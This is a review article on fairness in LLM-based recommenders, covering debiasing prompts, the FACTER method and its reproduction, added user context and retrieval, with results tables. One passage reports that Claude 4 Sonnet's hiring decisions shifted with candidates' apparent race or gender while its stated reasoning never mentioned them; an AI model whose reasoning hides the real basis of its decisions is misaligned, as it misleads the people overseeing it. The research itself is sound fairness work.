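Rotar and colleagues wrote three instructions that anyone could paste into a prompt. The first gives the model the role of an unbiased recommender that doesn't discriminate by gender, age or other sensitive attributes. The second tells it to reflect on biases that could come from what it knows or infers about the user, and to be fair to every group. The third is the same as the second but names the attribute, such as gender.

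They tested these on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with 300 users of a job site and 300 readers of Microsoft News. Each prompt listed ten items from the user's record and asked for five new titles. To signal gender, the researchers replaced "this user" with "him", "her" or "them". To signal age, they used roles such as "a college student", with four roles for jobs and six for news. The models always picked the most probable token, so any difference between two lists came from the prompt, not chance. The researchers ran every version of the prompt for every user, which produced 66,600 answers.

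The table gives SNSR, the difference between the highest and lowest Jaccard similarity of any group's list to the neutral list. It leaves out the near-zero scores for age on news, which don't reflect fairness.

| Task and attribute | Model | No instruction | Unbiased role | General instruction | Attribute named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, gender | Gemma | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.180 |
| Jobs, gender | Llama | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.121 | 0.027 |
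| Jobs, gender | Mistral | 0.106 | 0.158 | 0.129 | 0.080 |
| Jobs, age | Gemma | 0.571 | 0.366 | 0.467 | 0.360 |
| Jobs, age | Llama | 0.504 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 0.191 |
| Jobs, age | Mistral | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.286 | 0.293 |
| News, gender | Gemma | 0.223 | 0.265 | 0.134 | 0.195 |
| News, gender | Llama | 0.138 | 0.125 | 0.068 | 0.091 |
| News, gender | Mistral | 0.035 | 0.082 | 0.035 | 0.083 |

The best result was for Llama on jobs by age. With the general instruction, SNSV (the standard deviation across groups) fell from 0.208 to 0.054, the 74% improvement that the paper's abstract mentions. The worst was for Gemma on jobs by gender, where all three instructions nearly tripled SNSR. Every instruction also more than doubled Gemma's gap on each of the researchers' three other similarity measures, one of which compares the meaning of titles instead of their exact words.

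The gap narrowed in 15 of the 27 comparisons with the plain prompt. Naming the attribute narrowed it in seven of nine cases, the general instruction in five and the unbiased role in three. Some of the smaller changes could be due to which users were sampled, since an average similarity over 300 users can have a standard error of up to 0.03.

The instructions worked best where the gap was large to begin with. For job recommendations, they narrowed the age gap in eight of nine cases, but the much smaller gender gap in only two. Perhaps an instruction about bias increases a pronoun's effect on the answer.

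The range can also narrow without the lists moving closer to the neutral one. For gender, the lists were most like the neutral list when the prompt had no instruction or only the unbiased role, while for age they were most like it when the instruction named the attribute. Someone aiming for identical lists might therefore choose a different wording from someone who looks only at SNSR.

### The cost in accuracy

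Rotar and colleagues measured accuracy by how close in meaning the suggested titles were to five the user had actually chosen. For news, they compared categories instead, because headlines vary so much. Gemma and Mistral lost little or no accuracy. Llama lost accuracy, but the amount is uncertain because the accuracy table's headings conflict with the paper's text about which column belongs to which instruction. The numbers fit the text if the columns are in the same order as in the paper's fairness table.

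Llama's largest gain in fairness was on jobs by age, but its accuracy fell by at least a tenth. Its accuracy score, averaged across the four roles, was 0.413 without an instruction. With the general instruction, it was 0.368 if the text is right and 0.293 if the headings are. On news by gender, the same instruction halved Llama's gap but reduced its accuracy by about a quarter on either reading. These drops are hard to reconcile with the abstract, which describes effectiveness as comparable.

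Naming the attribute may be the better choice for Llama. For job recommendations, with age as the attribute, it reduced SNSR from 0.504 to 0.191, and if the text is right, accuracy fell only to 0.407.

These accuracy scores can't show whether some of the differences between age groups were useful. The researchers presented each real user as a student, a parent, a professional and a senior citizen in turn, but always compared the suggestions with the same five choices. A real student might have wanted an internship that a professional wouldn't.

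### Over-correction

A fairness instruction can also overcorrect recommendations. Rotar and colleagues checked for this in news recommendations by comparing the numbers of male and female words, such as "he" and "she", in the suggested headlines. The general instruction gave the most balanced headlines across pronouns and models. When the instruction named gender and the prompt said "her", the headlines contained disproportionately many female words. The researchers also read the answers and found more news about women's achievements and women's sports, while the lists for "him" and "them" were largely unchanged.

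Such a list would poorly serve a woman who mostly reads about finance. It is based on her gender rather than her reading, so it is also a stereotype, although a more flattering one. SNSR alone would not have revealed the problem, since it fell for both Gemma and Llama under this instruction. The word count can also miss bias in job recommendations, because job titles rarely contain gendered words. To check jobs, an auditor would have to count the fields or seniority levels recommended to each group.

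Models can also overcorrect when told to be unbiased. Wang and colleagues found that some denied real differences between groups, and the instruction may suppress cultural knowledge that a good answer needs.

Overcorrection might begin in training, before anyone adds an instruction. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested six models on three tasks. All 22 gender biases it detected favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. As one possible explanation, it hypothesizes that safety training overcorrects. Testing this would require comparing a model before and after that training.

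### When the prompt gets longer

Research on hiring suggests that a fairness instruction that works in a short test may fail in a realistic prompt. The results may not fully apply to recommendations, because hiring models choose between people instead of suggesting options to a user, but the instructions are much the same.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview candidates whose CVs differed only in the race or gender suggested by the name. They tried four anti-bias instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles. In a simple prompt, all of the models had gaps in interview rates close to zero. They then kept the instructions but added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its public careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew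 from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no.

Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the bias, but it came back when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in one company's description was causing it, but deleting that language made little difference.

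The models' reasoning did not reveal the bias either. For 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned those attributes.

In this case, a more demanding remedy worked better than the instruction. For the open models, Karvonen and Marks edited the internal activity at every layer, moving it to the midpoint between the two groups along the directions for race and gender. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. In *Fair on the Surface?*, by contrast, removing the gender direction from five layers made film and book recommendations less alike. Editing every layer may explain the better result, but so may the simpler task, since a yes-or-no answer can vary much less than a list of titles.

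Other research has found instructions unreliable. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) used Japanese CVs and told five models to disregard the candidate's name and gender, but all five still favoured women. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared several published debiasing prompts and found that none consistently removed the correlation between a model's original biases and its biases after prompting. In one test of a single prompt, this correlation was 0.08 for nationality but 0.99 for socioeconomic status.

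### Searching for a better wording

A developer can search for wording that suits a particular model. Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* for predictions such as whether a person in census data earns over $50,000. They first wrote instructions by hand, telling models to ignore sex, to predict high incomes for women and men at the same rate, or to predict them slightly more often for women. These instructions helped some models, but none worked consistently across all four models.

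They then had the language model write the instructions itself. In each of 100 rounds, it received three earlier instructions, with the rates of positive predictions each had produced for men and women, and proposed a new one. They measured success by dividing the lower rate by the higher, so 1 means parity. On the census data, the best instructions raised this ratio from 0.78 to 0.94 for Llama 3 8B, from 0.51 to 0.95 for Mixtral 8x7B and from 0.36 to 0.55 for Mistral 7B. Across three models and four data sets, the ratio reached at least 0.9 in 11 of 12 cases. Accuracy rose in half the cases and never fell by more than 5 percentage points.

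These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers used parity on the test data to choose among the instructions. The best of 100 instructions will look good partly by luck when it is tested on the same data used to select it. A developer who uses this method for recommendations should choose the wording on one set of users and report its results on another.

### How FACTER rewrites the prompt

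Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram proposed FACTER in 2025, a method that adjusts the prompt while a recommender is in use and needs no access to the model's parameters. This description follows *Reproducing FACTER* (2026), in which Miró López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues rebuilt the method from the paper and the published code.

FACTER first gives each recommendation a score:

$$S = d + 0.7\,\Delta$$

The prediction error $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity between the recommended film and the one the user went on to choose. The fairness penalty $\Delta$ is the largest distance between the user's recommendation and those for users with a very similar history but different demographics. For example, the penalty grows if a woman and a man who have watched almost the same films get dissimilar recommendations. The model suggests ten films, but the score covers only the first one that matches a title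 in the catalogue.

FACTER then sets a threshold by conformal prediction, a method that uses a sample of past cases to decide which new ones are unusual. It computes the scores for the sample and puts the threshold $Q$ at the 90th percentile. If new requests resemble the sample, about 90% of them should score below $Q$. But the threshold is based on the model's own usual behaviour, and a heavily biased model gets a higher one, so a score below $Q$ does not mean that a recommendation is fair.

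When a recommendation scores above the threshold, FACTER counts a violation and stores the user's group along with features of the film, such as its genre. It keeps the latest 50 violations. Once the same group and feature have appeared together three times, it adds a rule to the prompt. For example, if romance films recommended to women keep causing violations, the rule is to avoid recommending romance to women. The prompt can hold up to five rules.

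A rule like this treats groups differently by design. It takes romance films away from women who love them and leaves men's recommendations alone.

Each violation also changes the threshold:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = 0.95\,Q_{\text{old}} + 0.05\,S$$

Since $S$ is above $Q$ whenever this happens, the threshold can only rise. Suppose it starts at 0.93 and a recommendation scores 1.49. The threshold rises to 0.96, and after ten such violations it is about 1.16. A recommendation that scores 1.1 would have been a violation at the start, but now it passes.

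Fayyazi and colleagues reported that violations fell from 112 to 5 on MovieLens and from 198 to 18 on Amazon film reviews, with little loss of accuracy. Parts of their paper suggest that the threshold falls over time, and one equation suggests that it stays fixed, but the published code raises it as described above. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues followed the code, which also gave the results closest to the original ones.

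### What the reproduction found

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues added a comparison that the original study lacked, a static instruction to recommend according to viewing history, not demographics, and to avoid reinforcing stereotypes. They also counted violations twice, once against FACTER's moving threshold and once against the initial threshold, kept fixed.

The researchers ran each method three times on 750 test cases from MovieLens and 1,125 from Amazon. In one task the model could name any film, and in the other it ranked 40 candidates. The prompts stated the user's gender, age and occupation. The Amazon data doesn't include these, so they assigned them at random. The table shows averages for Llama 3 8B, with FACTER measured on its third pass through the test cases. Counterfactual distance measures how far the recommendations move when the stated demographics change, so lower is better.

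| Data and task | Method | Violations, moving threshold | Violations, fixed threshold | Counterfactual distance | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, any film | No instruction | | 42.7 | 0.667 | 0.035 |
| MovieLens, any film | Static instruction | | 41.0 | 0.683 | 0.030 |
| MovieLens, any film | FACTER | 9.0 | 35.3 | 0.702 | 0.029 |
| Amazon, any film | No instruction | | 107.7 | 0.879 | 0.004 |
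| Amazon, any film | Static instruction | | 91.3 | 0.906 | 0.004 |
| Amazon, any film | FACTER | 3.0 | 110.7 | 0.922 | 0.003 |
| MovieLens, ranking | No instruction | | 61.3 | 0.533 | 0.466 |
| MovieLens, ranking | Static instruction | | 55.7 | 0.534 | 0.456 |
| MovieLens, ranking | FACTER | 7.7 | 60.3 | 0.553 | 0.438 |
| Amazon, ranking | No instruction | | 92.0 | 0.715 | 0.448 |
| Amazon, ranking | Static instruction | | 91.3 | 0.681 | 0.458 |
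| Amazon, ranking | FACTER | 1.7 | 88.7 | 0.707 | 0.451 |

FACTER had few violations in every setting when measured against its own moving threshold, but about as many as the untreated model when measured against the fixed threshold. The largest drop in violations, from 42.7 to 35.3, is close to the variation between runs, and the count rose from 45.3 to 60.0 with Llama 2 7B. The counterfactual distance was worse with FACTER than with no instruction in three of the four settings. It was worse for all three models tested when they could name any film on MovieLens.

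The counterfactual distances also include some noise because the models picked words partly at random. The researchers did not report how much the lists differed when the same request was repeated.

In the ranking task, the static instruction, which involves no monitoring, did about as well as FACTER. Neither differed much from using no instruction, so the result only weakly supports either method.

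The results were better for group averages. The researchers call their group measure SNSR, but they compute it as the largest distance between the average recommendations of two groups. When the models could name any film on MovieLens, this distance changed as follows:

| Attribute | No instruction | Static instruction | FACTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Age | 0.143 | 0.104 | 0.088 |
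| Occupation | 0.091 | 0.055 | 0.072 |

Both methods brought the groups' averages closer together, and the static instruction achieved most of the improvement. But the counterfactual distances suggest that individual users' lists still changed with their stated gender or age.

The reproduction doesn't resolve the original accuracy claims. Fayyazi and colleagues reported an NDCG of 0.445 for FACTER on MovieLens, compared with 0.029 in the reproduction. They don't specify which films counted as correct. They seem to describe one correct film per user, but their NDCG is higher than their recall, which is only possible with several. Counting more films as correct could explain part of the difference.

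### Measures that move with the method

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues also broke down the violation scores in the MovieLens ranking task. The average fairness penalty among violations rose from 0.872 in the first pass to 1.283 in the third. They conclude that the "avoid" rules did not work and that FACTER reduced its violation count mainly by loosening the threshold.

The second conclusion is well supported, but the rise in the penalty is partly an effect of the threshold itself. As the threshold goes up, milder cases stop counting as violations and only the most extreme remain, so their average rises even if the recommendations stay the same. Averaging over all recommendations avoids this. Violations were 2.31% of cases in the first pass and 1.02% in the third, and the penalty for the other cases averaged 0.0005 and then 0.0064. The overall averages are therefore

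$$0.0231 \times 0.872 + 0.9769 \times 0.0005 = 0.021$$

$$0.0102 \times 1.283 + 0.9898 \times 0.0064 = 0.019$$

The number of violations more than halved, but the penalty hardly changed. The rules therefore seem to have had little effect on how fair the recommendations were.

The same thing can happen with any method that adjusts its own measure of success. A developer can guard against this by fixing the threshold before the test and applying the same threshold to every method, including the untreated model.

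*FAIDER* reported a much smaller counterfactual gap than FACTER, but if FACTER is no better than a plain prompt, this is weak evidence that FAIDER works well. A comparison that included the untreated model and two or three static instructions would be more informative, since Rotar and colleagues' results show how much can depend on an instruction's wording.

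## Adding facts about the user to the prompt

Adding facts about the user to the prompt gives the model information that a fairness instruction does not. If a model relies on gender or class because the prompt contains little else about the user, adding the user's grades, field of study, location or tastes should reduce that reliance. The evidence supports this for some facts, but others have little effect or give the model a new basis for stereotyping.

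### Grades instead of guesses

The clearest support comes from the school-counselling study by Adamczyk and colleagues, which used 900 descriptions of American pupils at nine levels of detail. Some descriptions contained little more than a label, some used vague adjectives such as "hardworking", and others gave concrete facts: the pupil's grade average, attendance and disciplinary record. At each level, the researchers compared each group's average rating on the four-point scale with that of an unlabelled student.

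The difference averaged 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete ones. For economic class, it fell from 0.31 with the label alone to 0.08 when the description gave middling grades and attendance. For race, it fell from 0.15 to 0.06. Very good grades could shrink the difference artificially, since a pupil near the top of the scale has little room to gain from a favourable label. Middling grades are a better test because they leave room in both directions.

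Adjectives were less effective than figures at reducing bias. When a description was negative but contained no figures, the models rated students from nearly every labelled demographic group higher than a student with no label. In selection for gifted programmes, they rated African American boys 0.56 points higher than the unlabelled student.

Adding figures to the prompt didn't remove every difference either. One question asked whether a pupil's problems came from lack of effort or from outside circumstances. The models' answers put 0.25 points more blame on immigrant pupils than on the unlabelled student when the prompt used positive adjectives, but 0.30 points less when it gave middling grades and attendance. DeepSeek Reasoner was an exception to the overall pattern, since it still rated labelled pupils 0.29 points higher on average with the same figures.

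### The university audit's two added prompts

Recommending universities is harder than rating a pupil because the model has to come up with the options itself. Shailya and colleagues separately tested two additions to their basic request. The first limited the request to universities "regionally accessible from my location". The request gave the student's nationality but not where they lived, so this addition supplied a constraint but no new fact, and the model still had to guess the location.

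The table shows how the addition changed the Geographic Representation Scores of seven countries, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Country | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 0 → 0.52 | 0.52 → 0.58 | 0.52 → 0.53 |
| Nigeria | 0 → 0.34 | 0.29 → 0.38 | 0 → 0.37 |
| South Africa | 0.92 → 0 | 0.84 → 0 | 0.86 → 0 |
| Italy | 0.90 → 0 | 0.81 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Germany | 0 → 0 | 0.92 → 0 | 0.98 → 0 |
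| India | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Brazil | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The gains for Ghana and Nigeria suggest that the models could already name universities there that they hadn't offered before. The zeros are harder to explain, because the invented students included nationals of all seven countries. Llama had named all 11 South African universities in the catalogue when answering the basic request, so a lack of information can't explain why it dropped them. A zero can also mean that a model named only a country's lowest-ranked university. The audit may also miss a university if the model writes its name differently from the catalogue, for example in English instead of Portuguese for a Brazilian university. The zeros for India and Brazil therefore don't prove that the models had no information about good universities there.

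The universities' average reputation fell sharply, while accessibility changed little:

| Model | Reputation | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.59 → 0.30 | 0.13 → 0.15 |
| Llama | 0.85 → 0.54 | 0.31 → 0.40 |
| Mistral | 0.74 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.17 |

Some loss of reputation was unavoidable, since a student from Fiji has few highly ranked universities nearby. The small change in accessibility is more worrying. The audit measures distance between capital cities, so any university in the student's own country should score 1. If the scores follow the published formula, at most 40% of Llama's suggestions and 17% of Mistral's were in the student's own country. So most suggestions were still abroad even when students asked for somewhere accessible, though some may have been in neighbouring countries.

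The request widened the range of countries from 22 to 37 for Gemma and from 27 to 43 for Mistral, while Llama's stayed at about 60. But it reduced the number of different programmes by 57% for Gemma, 68% for Llama and 70% for Mistral. Llama's number fell even though the audit recorded twice as many suggestions from it as for the basic request.

The second addition gave the student's field of study and described "a strong academic record with distinction and stellar internships". The models still suggested social policy to women and transgender engineering students, but the paper shows this in a chart without giving rates, so it's unclear whether the extra information reduced the stereotyping or had no effect. An engineering student may want to move into social policy, but nothing in these requests made that more likely for women than for men. The paper also doesn't report whether the strong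 record led the models to suggest better universities to poorer students, which would have directly tested for digital gatekeeping.

Shailya and colleagues conclude that prompts alone cannot close the models' knowledge gaps, and that fairness-aware losses or essential context data may be needed. They tested neither, and the failure of two added prompts doesn't show that either would work. Their results also seem to involve different problems. With Ghana, the models had some knowledge but did not readily use it, which a fairness-aware loss might correct. With the engineering students, the prompt already contained the relevant fact but the models gave it too little weight, so more facts of the same kind might not help.

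### One sentence about identity against 25 titles

In *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, Gan and Dong (2026) tested whether a long record of a user's tastes outweighs a demographic label. For real users of a film site and a music site, they gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-8B a list of 25 titles that the user had liked, then added one sentence, such as "The user's profile: gender is female."

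They compared the resulting lists with those based on the titles alone, using a distance from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top ranks. Harmless changes in wording also affect a language model's output, so the researchers reworded the request in three ways without mentioning identity. Rewording alone moved the lists by 0.45 to 0.61 on average, depending on the model and data set. The identity sentence moved them by 0.52 to 0.64, which was more than rewording did in all six combinations of model and data set, but only by 0.03 to 0.08.

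The direction of the change is better evidence than its size. In all six combinations, the identity sentence moved the lists towards titles that were more popular with the user's own group than with users in general. Even a woman who had listed 25 favourite films got more of the films that women on the site typically liked when the prompt included that sentence. Every prompt contained 25 titles, so the experiment can't show whether a shorter history would make the models rely more on gender. Gan and Dong also didn't compare accuracy with and without the identity sentence, so the shift may have improved some users' lists.

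They then tried to correct the shift by re-ranking. The model suggested 30 titles, and a program kept the first five in place and moved down the others that were most popular with the user's group. The adjustment was stronger for users whose histories were less typical of the group. Re-ranking reduced the average shift towards the group's favourites from 0.061 to 0.023 and raised the hit rate from 84% to 88%, while NDCG fell slightly. A developer who already has the user's history could first try leaving out the identity sentence, which is simpler.

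The format of personal information may matter too. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models details of 1,000 people from the World Values Survey, a study of beliefs and attitudes, and compared the models' answers with each person's own. One version of the prompt listed facts such as age, education and occupation, while another contained an invented conversation about careers or investments, based on the same facts. With the list, in 80.8% of cases GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the typical answers of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. With the conversation, this happened in 32.4% of cases. Chance would give about 50%.

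The conversation made GPT-5.1's answers less like the group's but no more like the person's own. The correlation between its answers and the person's was 0.61 with the list of facts, 0.58 with no information, and 0.54 or 0.57 with the conversation, depending on the topic. The task did not involve recommendations.

### Context that introduces new stereotypes

Das and Sakib compared film, song and book recommendations made with and without context. A basic prompt might ask for 25 films for a 40-year-old female chef. The longer version added whether she grew up in an affluent or impoverished family, was introverted or extroverted, and lived in a rural or metropolitan area. It also described her as enjoying a broad range of genres, which gives the model almost no information about her tastes.

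To measure bias, they counted the titles of one genre in each list and trained a classifier to guess the user's group from that number. They report three measures. Statistical parity difference (SPD) and equal opportunity difference (EOD) are fair at 0, while disparate impact (DI) is fair at 1, so a fall in DI means more bias. Let $h$ be the share of the first group that the classifier identifies correctly, and $f$ the share of the second group that it mistakes for the first. Nearly all of the published figures fit

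$$\text{SPD} = h - f, \qquad \text{DI} = \frac{f}{h}, \qquad \text{EOD} = h$$

This makes EOD a poor guide to fairness here. If the two groups got identical lists and the classifier put everyone in the first group, SPD and DI would both be perfectly fair, but EOD would have its worst value, 1. The results for nine comparisons with GPT-3.5 were:

| Measure | Fair value | Average without context | Average with context | Comparisons that got worse |
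|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPD | 0 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 8 of 9 |
| DI | 1 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 8 of 9 |
| EOD | 0 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 4 of 9 |

Das and Sakib conclude that context tends to reduce fairness, but the context they added introduced new differences between the groups they compared. For example, they asked whether affluent writers got more romantic films than impoverished athletes. The prompts without context differed only in occupation, while those with context also differed in wealth, which could itself have made the lists diverge. To find out whether context makes a model rely less on occupation, they would have had to give the writers and the athletes the same background.

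These measures also show how consistently the lists differ, not by how much. If every writer got 13 romantic films and every athlete got 12, the classifier could separate them perfectly and SPD would be 1.

The comparisons of single attributes gave mixed results. With context added, comedians' share of the biographies recommended to comedians and writers fell from 92% to 79%. But the share of jazz songs recommended to 60-year-olds rather than 20-year-olds rose from 60% to 80%, and the gender gap for thrillers reversed, from favouring men to favouring women.

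The added details introduced new associations. The models recommended more science fiction to affluent users and more dramas to impoverished ones, and more hip-hop to extroverts than to introverts. Wealth, personality and place of residence are weak evidence of which films someone likes, so the models had to guess users' tastes.

*PerFairX* (Sah, 2025) also tested the effect of describing a user's personality, in a small study with five film and five music profiles. It compared a request for 15 popular titles for a general audience with requests that included the description. DeepSeek's lists fitted the users' personalities much better when the request described them, with scores rising from 0.28 to 0.85 for films and from 0.32 to 0.87 for music. ChatGPT's scores fell slightly. Both models scored lower on a second measure, which rated how well the genres suited the user's main traits.

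The reported gap between demographic groups widened for both models. For films, it rose from 0.24 to 0.73 with DeepSeek and from 0.68 to 0.83 with ChatGPT. Some of the personality descriptions also gave the user's gender and age, as in "a soft-spoken, creative young woman", so the wider gap may have nothing to do with personality. The starting figures are also suspect, because the general request was the same for everyone and said nothing about the user. ChatGPT had no basis for treating groups differently, so its gap of 0.68 must come from chance or from how the study calculated it. The fit scores are partly circular, because Sah inferred personality from the genres people liked and then judged the fit by the genres recommended.

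### Which facts to supply

Facts about the user seem to help most when they replace something the model would otherwise guess from a demographic label, such as a grade average guessed from class or an intended subject guessed from gender. For a student choosing a university, "I can pay $8,000 a year and would apply for scholarships" is more useful than "I have a low-class financial background", and "I live in Accra" is more useful than a nationality. Neither the university audit nor Das and Sakib tested replacements like these, because both kept the labels and added information to them.

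A developer can test whether added facts replace the model's guesses based on gender by sending four requests, several times each. The first pair has one request naming a man and one naming a woman, with no other details. The second pair is for the same people, with identical grades, budget and intended subject. If the man's and woman's recommendations are more alike in the second pair than in the first, the facts have reduced the model's reliance on gender.

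The same test is useful for chatbots that store facts about users and add them to later prompts. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) found that several high-performing models interpreted emotional situations differently for wealthy, well-connected users than for users facing economic or social barriers, and that demographic biases also affected the models' advice. A stored fact can therefore influence answers even when it isn't relevant to them.

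Even the right facts about the user help only if the model knows of suitable options and connects them with what the user wants. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) tested travel requests that began with an interest. Places in Southern Asia were well represented only when that interest was spiritual experiences, and Eastern Europe appeared only when it was architecture. A traveller who asks about food or music may get a list that suits their interests but leaves out both regions. Adding more facts about the traveller won't correct this, because the stereotype is about the places.

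## Supplying facts about the options through retrieval

Retrieval adds search results from a catalogue or the web to the prompt, so the model can recommend universities, employers or scholars that were rare or absent in its training text. Neither facts about the student nor a fairness-aware loss can supply information about universities the model has never learned about. Retrieval might bring in good universities from countries such as India and Brazil, which scored zero in the university audit whether or not the prompt also asked for somewhere accessible.

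Retrieval works well for factual questions. Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, tested models on multiple-choice questions about Latin American culture, which appears too rarely in pretraining text for models to memorise reliably. Giving a model facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, removed 72% of its errors, or 78% when the researchers built the graph with the test's topics in mind. Ordinary text retrieval did somewhat better than both. But these questions indicate what to search for, whereas a student asking for suggestions usually can't name the university they are missing.

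### Real names instead of invented ones

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, tested retrieval on recommendations. In August 2026 they asked GPT-5.6 Terra for doctors, hospitals, nursing homes and financial advisory firms in the 100 largest American metropolitan areas. They sent about 2,000 prompts with web search switched off and the same prompts with it on, then looked up every recommended name in an official register. The table shows how many names matched a provider in the right city:

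| Service | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 10.8% | 63.9% |
| Nursing homes | 32.7% | 71.2% |
| Hospitals | 48.3% | 52.5% |
| Advisory firms | 44.1% | 51.8% |

The true figures are probably higher, because a real provider counts as a miss if it is in a suburb or has changed its name. The gains were largest for doctors and nursing homes. Ibrahim and Zaki think there is less information about these on the web than about hospitals, though they didn't measure this.

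Search also narrowed a geographic gap. Without it, 53.4% of the advisory firms recommended in the largest third of the metropolitan areas matched the register, compared with 36.6% in the smallest third. With search, the difference was no longer statistically significant. This is an encouraging sign that search could reduce representation bias between places, but the audit covered only the United States and didn't record the providers' gender or ethnicity. Search also raised the cost per request from about 1 cent to 8 cents.

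### One request, step by step

Suppose a student in Accra asks for a master's programme in civil engineering that costs at most $8,000 a year. The system has a catalogue with one short document per programme. An embedding model turns the request and each document into vectors $q$ and $d$, and the search ranks the documents by cosine similarity:

$$s(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

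The program puts the five highest-ranking documents in the prompt, and the model recommends three programmes. Bias can return at four points.

The first is the catalogue. A catalogue based on a world ranking leaves out every unranked university, and no later step can restore them. It may also describe American programmes in detail but give Ghanaian ones only a line or two, without fees.

The second is the search, where a long English description full of engineering terms may match the request better than a short entry for an equally good programme. Similarity is also a poor way to enforce a budget, since a document that mentions $30,000 can still score as similar to a request that mentions $8,000. A database filter on fees would be more reliable, but it might drop every programme whose fee is missing.

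The third is the order of the documents in the prompt, because models can give more weight to some positions than others. The fourth is how the model uses the documents. The model might recommend a British programme because its entry mentions a high world ranking, even if a cheaper one nearby fits the request better.

### Bias from the documents and the search

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, provided early evidence that retrieval can change which group a model favors. They gave Llama 3 8B a topic and the subjects of two Wikipedia articles, and asked which subject was relevant to the topic. The model could also answer "both" or "neither". Without retrieval, it chose correctly 48.7% of the time when only the non-European subject was relevant and 36.6% when only the European one was. With retrieval, accuracy fell to 38.2% for non-European subjects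 and rose to 46.1% for European ones.

The search method affected fairness more than the other components that were varied. BM25, which matches words, tended to favour women in the gender version of the test. E5-large, which compares vectors, favoured men and ranked the correct documents about women lower than those about men. Most of the systems became more balanced when they retrieved five documents instead of one.

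In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) gave four models, including GPT-4o, document collections that ranged from entirely fair to entirely unfair. They found that making 20% of the documents unfair was enough to make the answers more biased. Biased examples about nationality also made GPT-4o's answers less fair in several race-related categories, even though the examples about race were fair. Some of the unfair documents were questions with stereotyped answers, similar to the test questions, so this was a harsher test than an ordinary university catalogue would be.

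Even retrieval from collections with no unfair documents made many results worse, with models choosing "unknown" less often and giving more stereotyped answers. This may matter less for recommendations, where the user wants the model to name something. But retrieval might also make a model advising a student more likely to guess when it would otherwise have asked about the student's interests.

Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also found that models refused to choose less often when given a retrieved document. They asked models to choose between a man and a woman who both fitted an occupation, such as Plato and Susanne Langer for philosophy. Without documents, Gemma 2 9B refused 97% of the time and Mistral 7B always refused. With one retrieved biography, the refusal rates fell to 15% for Gemma and 1% for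 Mistral.

Llama 3.1 8B never refused, so its results show more clearly where the bias entered. Converted from the paper's bias scores, women's shares were:

| Stage | Women's share |
|---|---|
| Llama's choices without documents | 46% |
| Biographies in the collection | 25% |
| Biographies the search ranked first | 10% |
| Llama's choices with one document | 10% |
| Llama's choices with five documents | 17% |

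The collection had few women, the search reduced their share further, and Llama's answers reflected the search results, though the prompt had instructed it to answer from the documents. Retrieval can also reduce bias if the documents are more balanced than the model. On political questions, where the collection had equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements, retrieving one document reduced Llama's share of liberal answers from 86% to 65%.

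Retrieval can favor one group even when the collection is balanced. In *Towards FairRAG*, Tikoo (2026) used 2,400 biographies of women and 2,400 of men, but an ordinary vector search gave women only 12.5% of the exposure, a measure that gives more weight to higher ranks. Retrieval can also overlook little-known options. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), an audit of 37,000 runs, found that chatbots with retrieval readily reached well-known brands but almost never the most obscure ones. The audit concerns popularity rather than demographics, but a small university could be overlooked in the same way.

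An auditor can trace a university recommender in the same way. For a sample of requests, they would record the share of African universities in the catalogue, the documents the search returns, the documents that reach the prompt, and the final recommendations. A sharp drop between two stages shows where to start investigating.

### Predicting the effect of each document

Zhao and colleagues tried to correct the bias by choosing and ordering the documents. They call their method FARO, but it has nothing to do with the reward-model method of the same name. It starts from a simple model of how documents influence answers. A biography of a woman counts as +1 and one of a man as −1. Let $E_p$ be the average of these values at position $p$ across all questions, and $R$ the share of answers that choose the woman minus the share that choose the man. With $k$ documents in the prompt,

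$$R \approx b + \sum_{p=1}^{k} w_p E_p$$

The weight $w_p$ measures how strongly a document at position $p$ influences the answer, and $b$ is mostly the model's own leaning.

To estimate the weights, the researchers controlled the chance of a woman's biography appearing at each position. They tried 36 combinations of these chances with two documents, 64 with three and 243 with five. They ran all the questions for each combination, then fitted the equation by linear regression.

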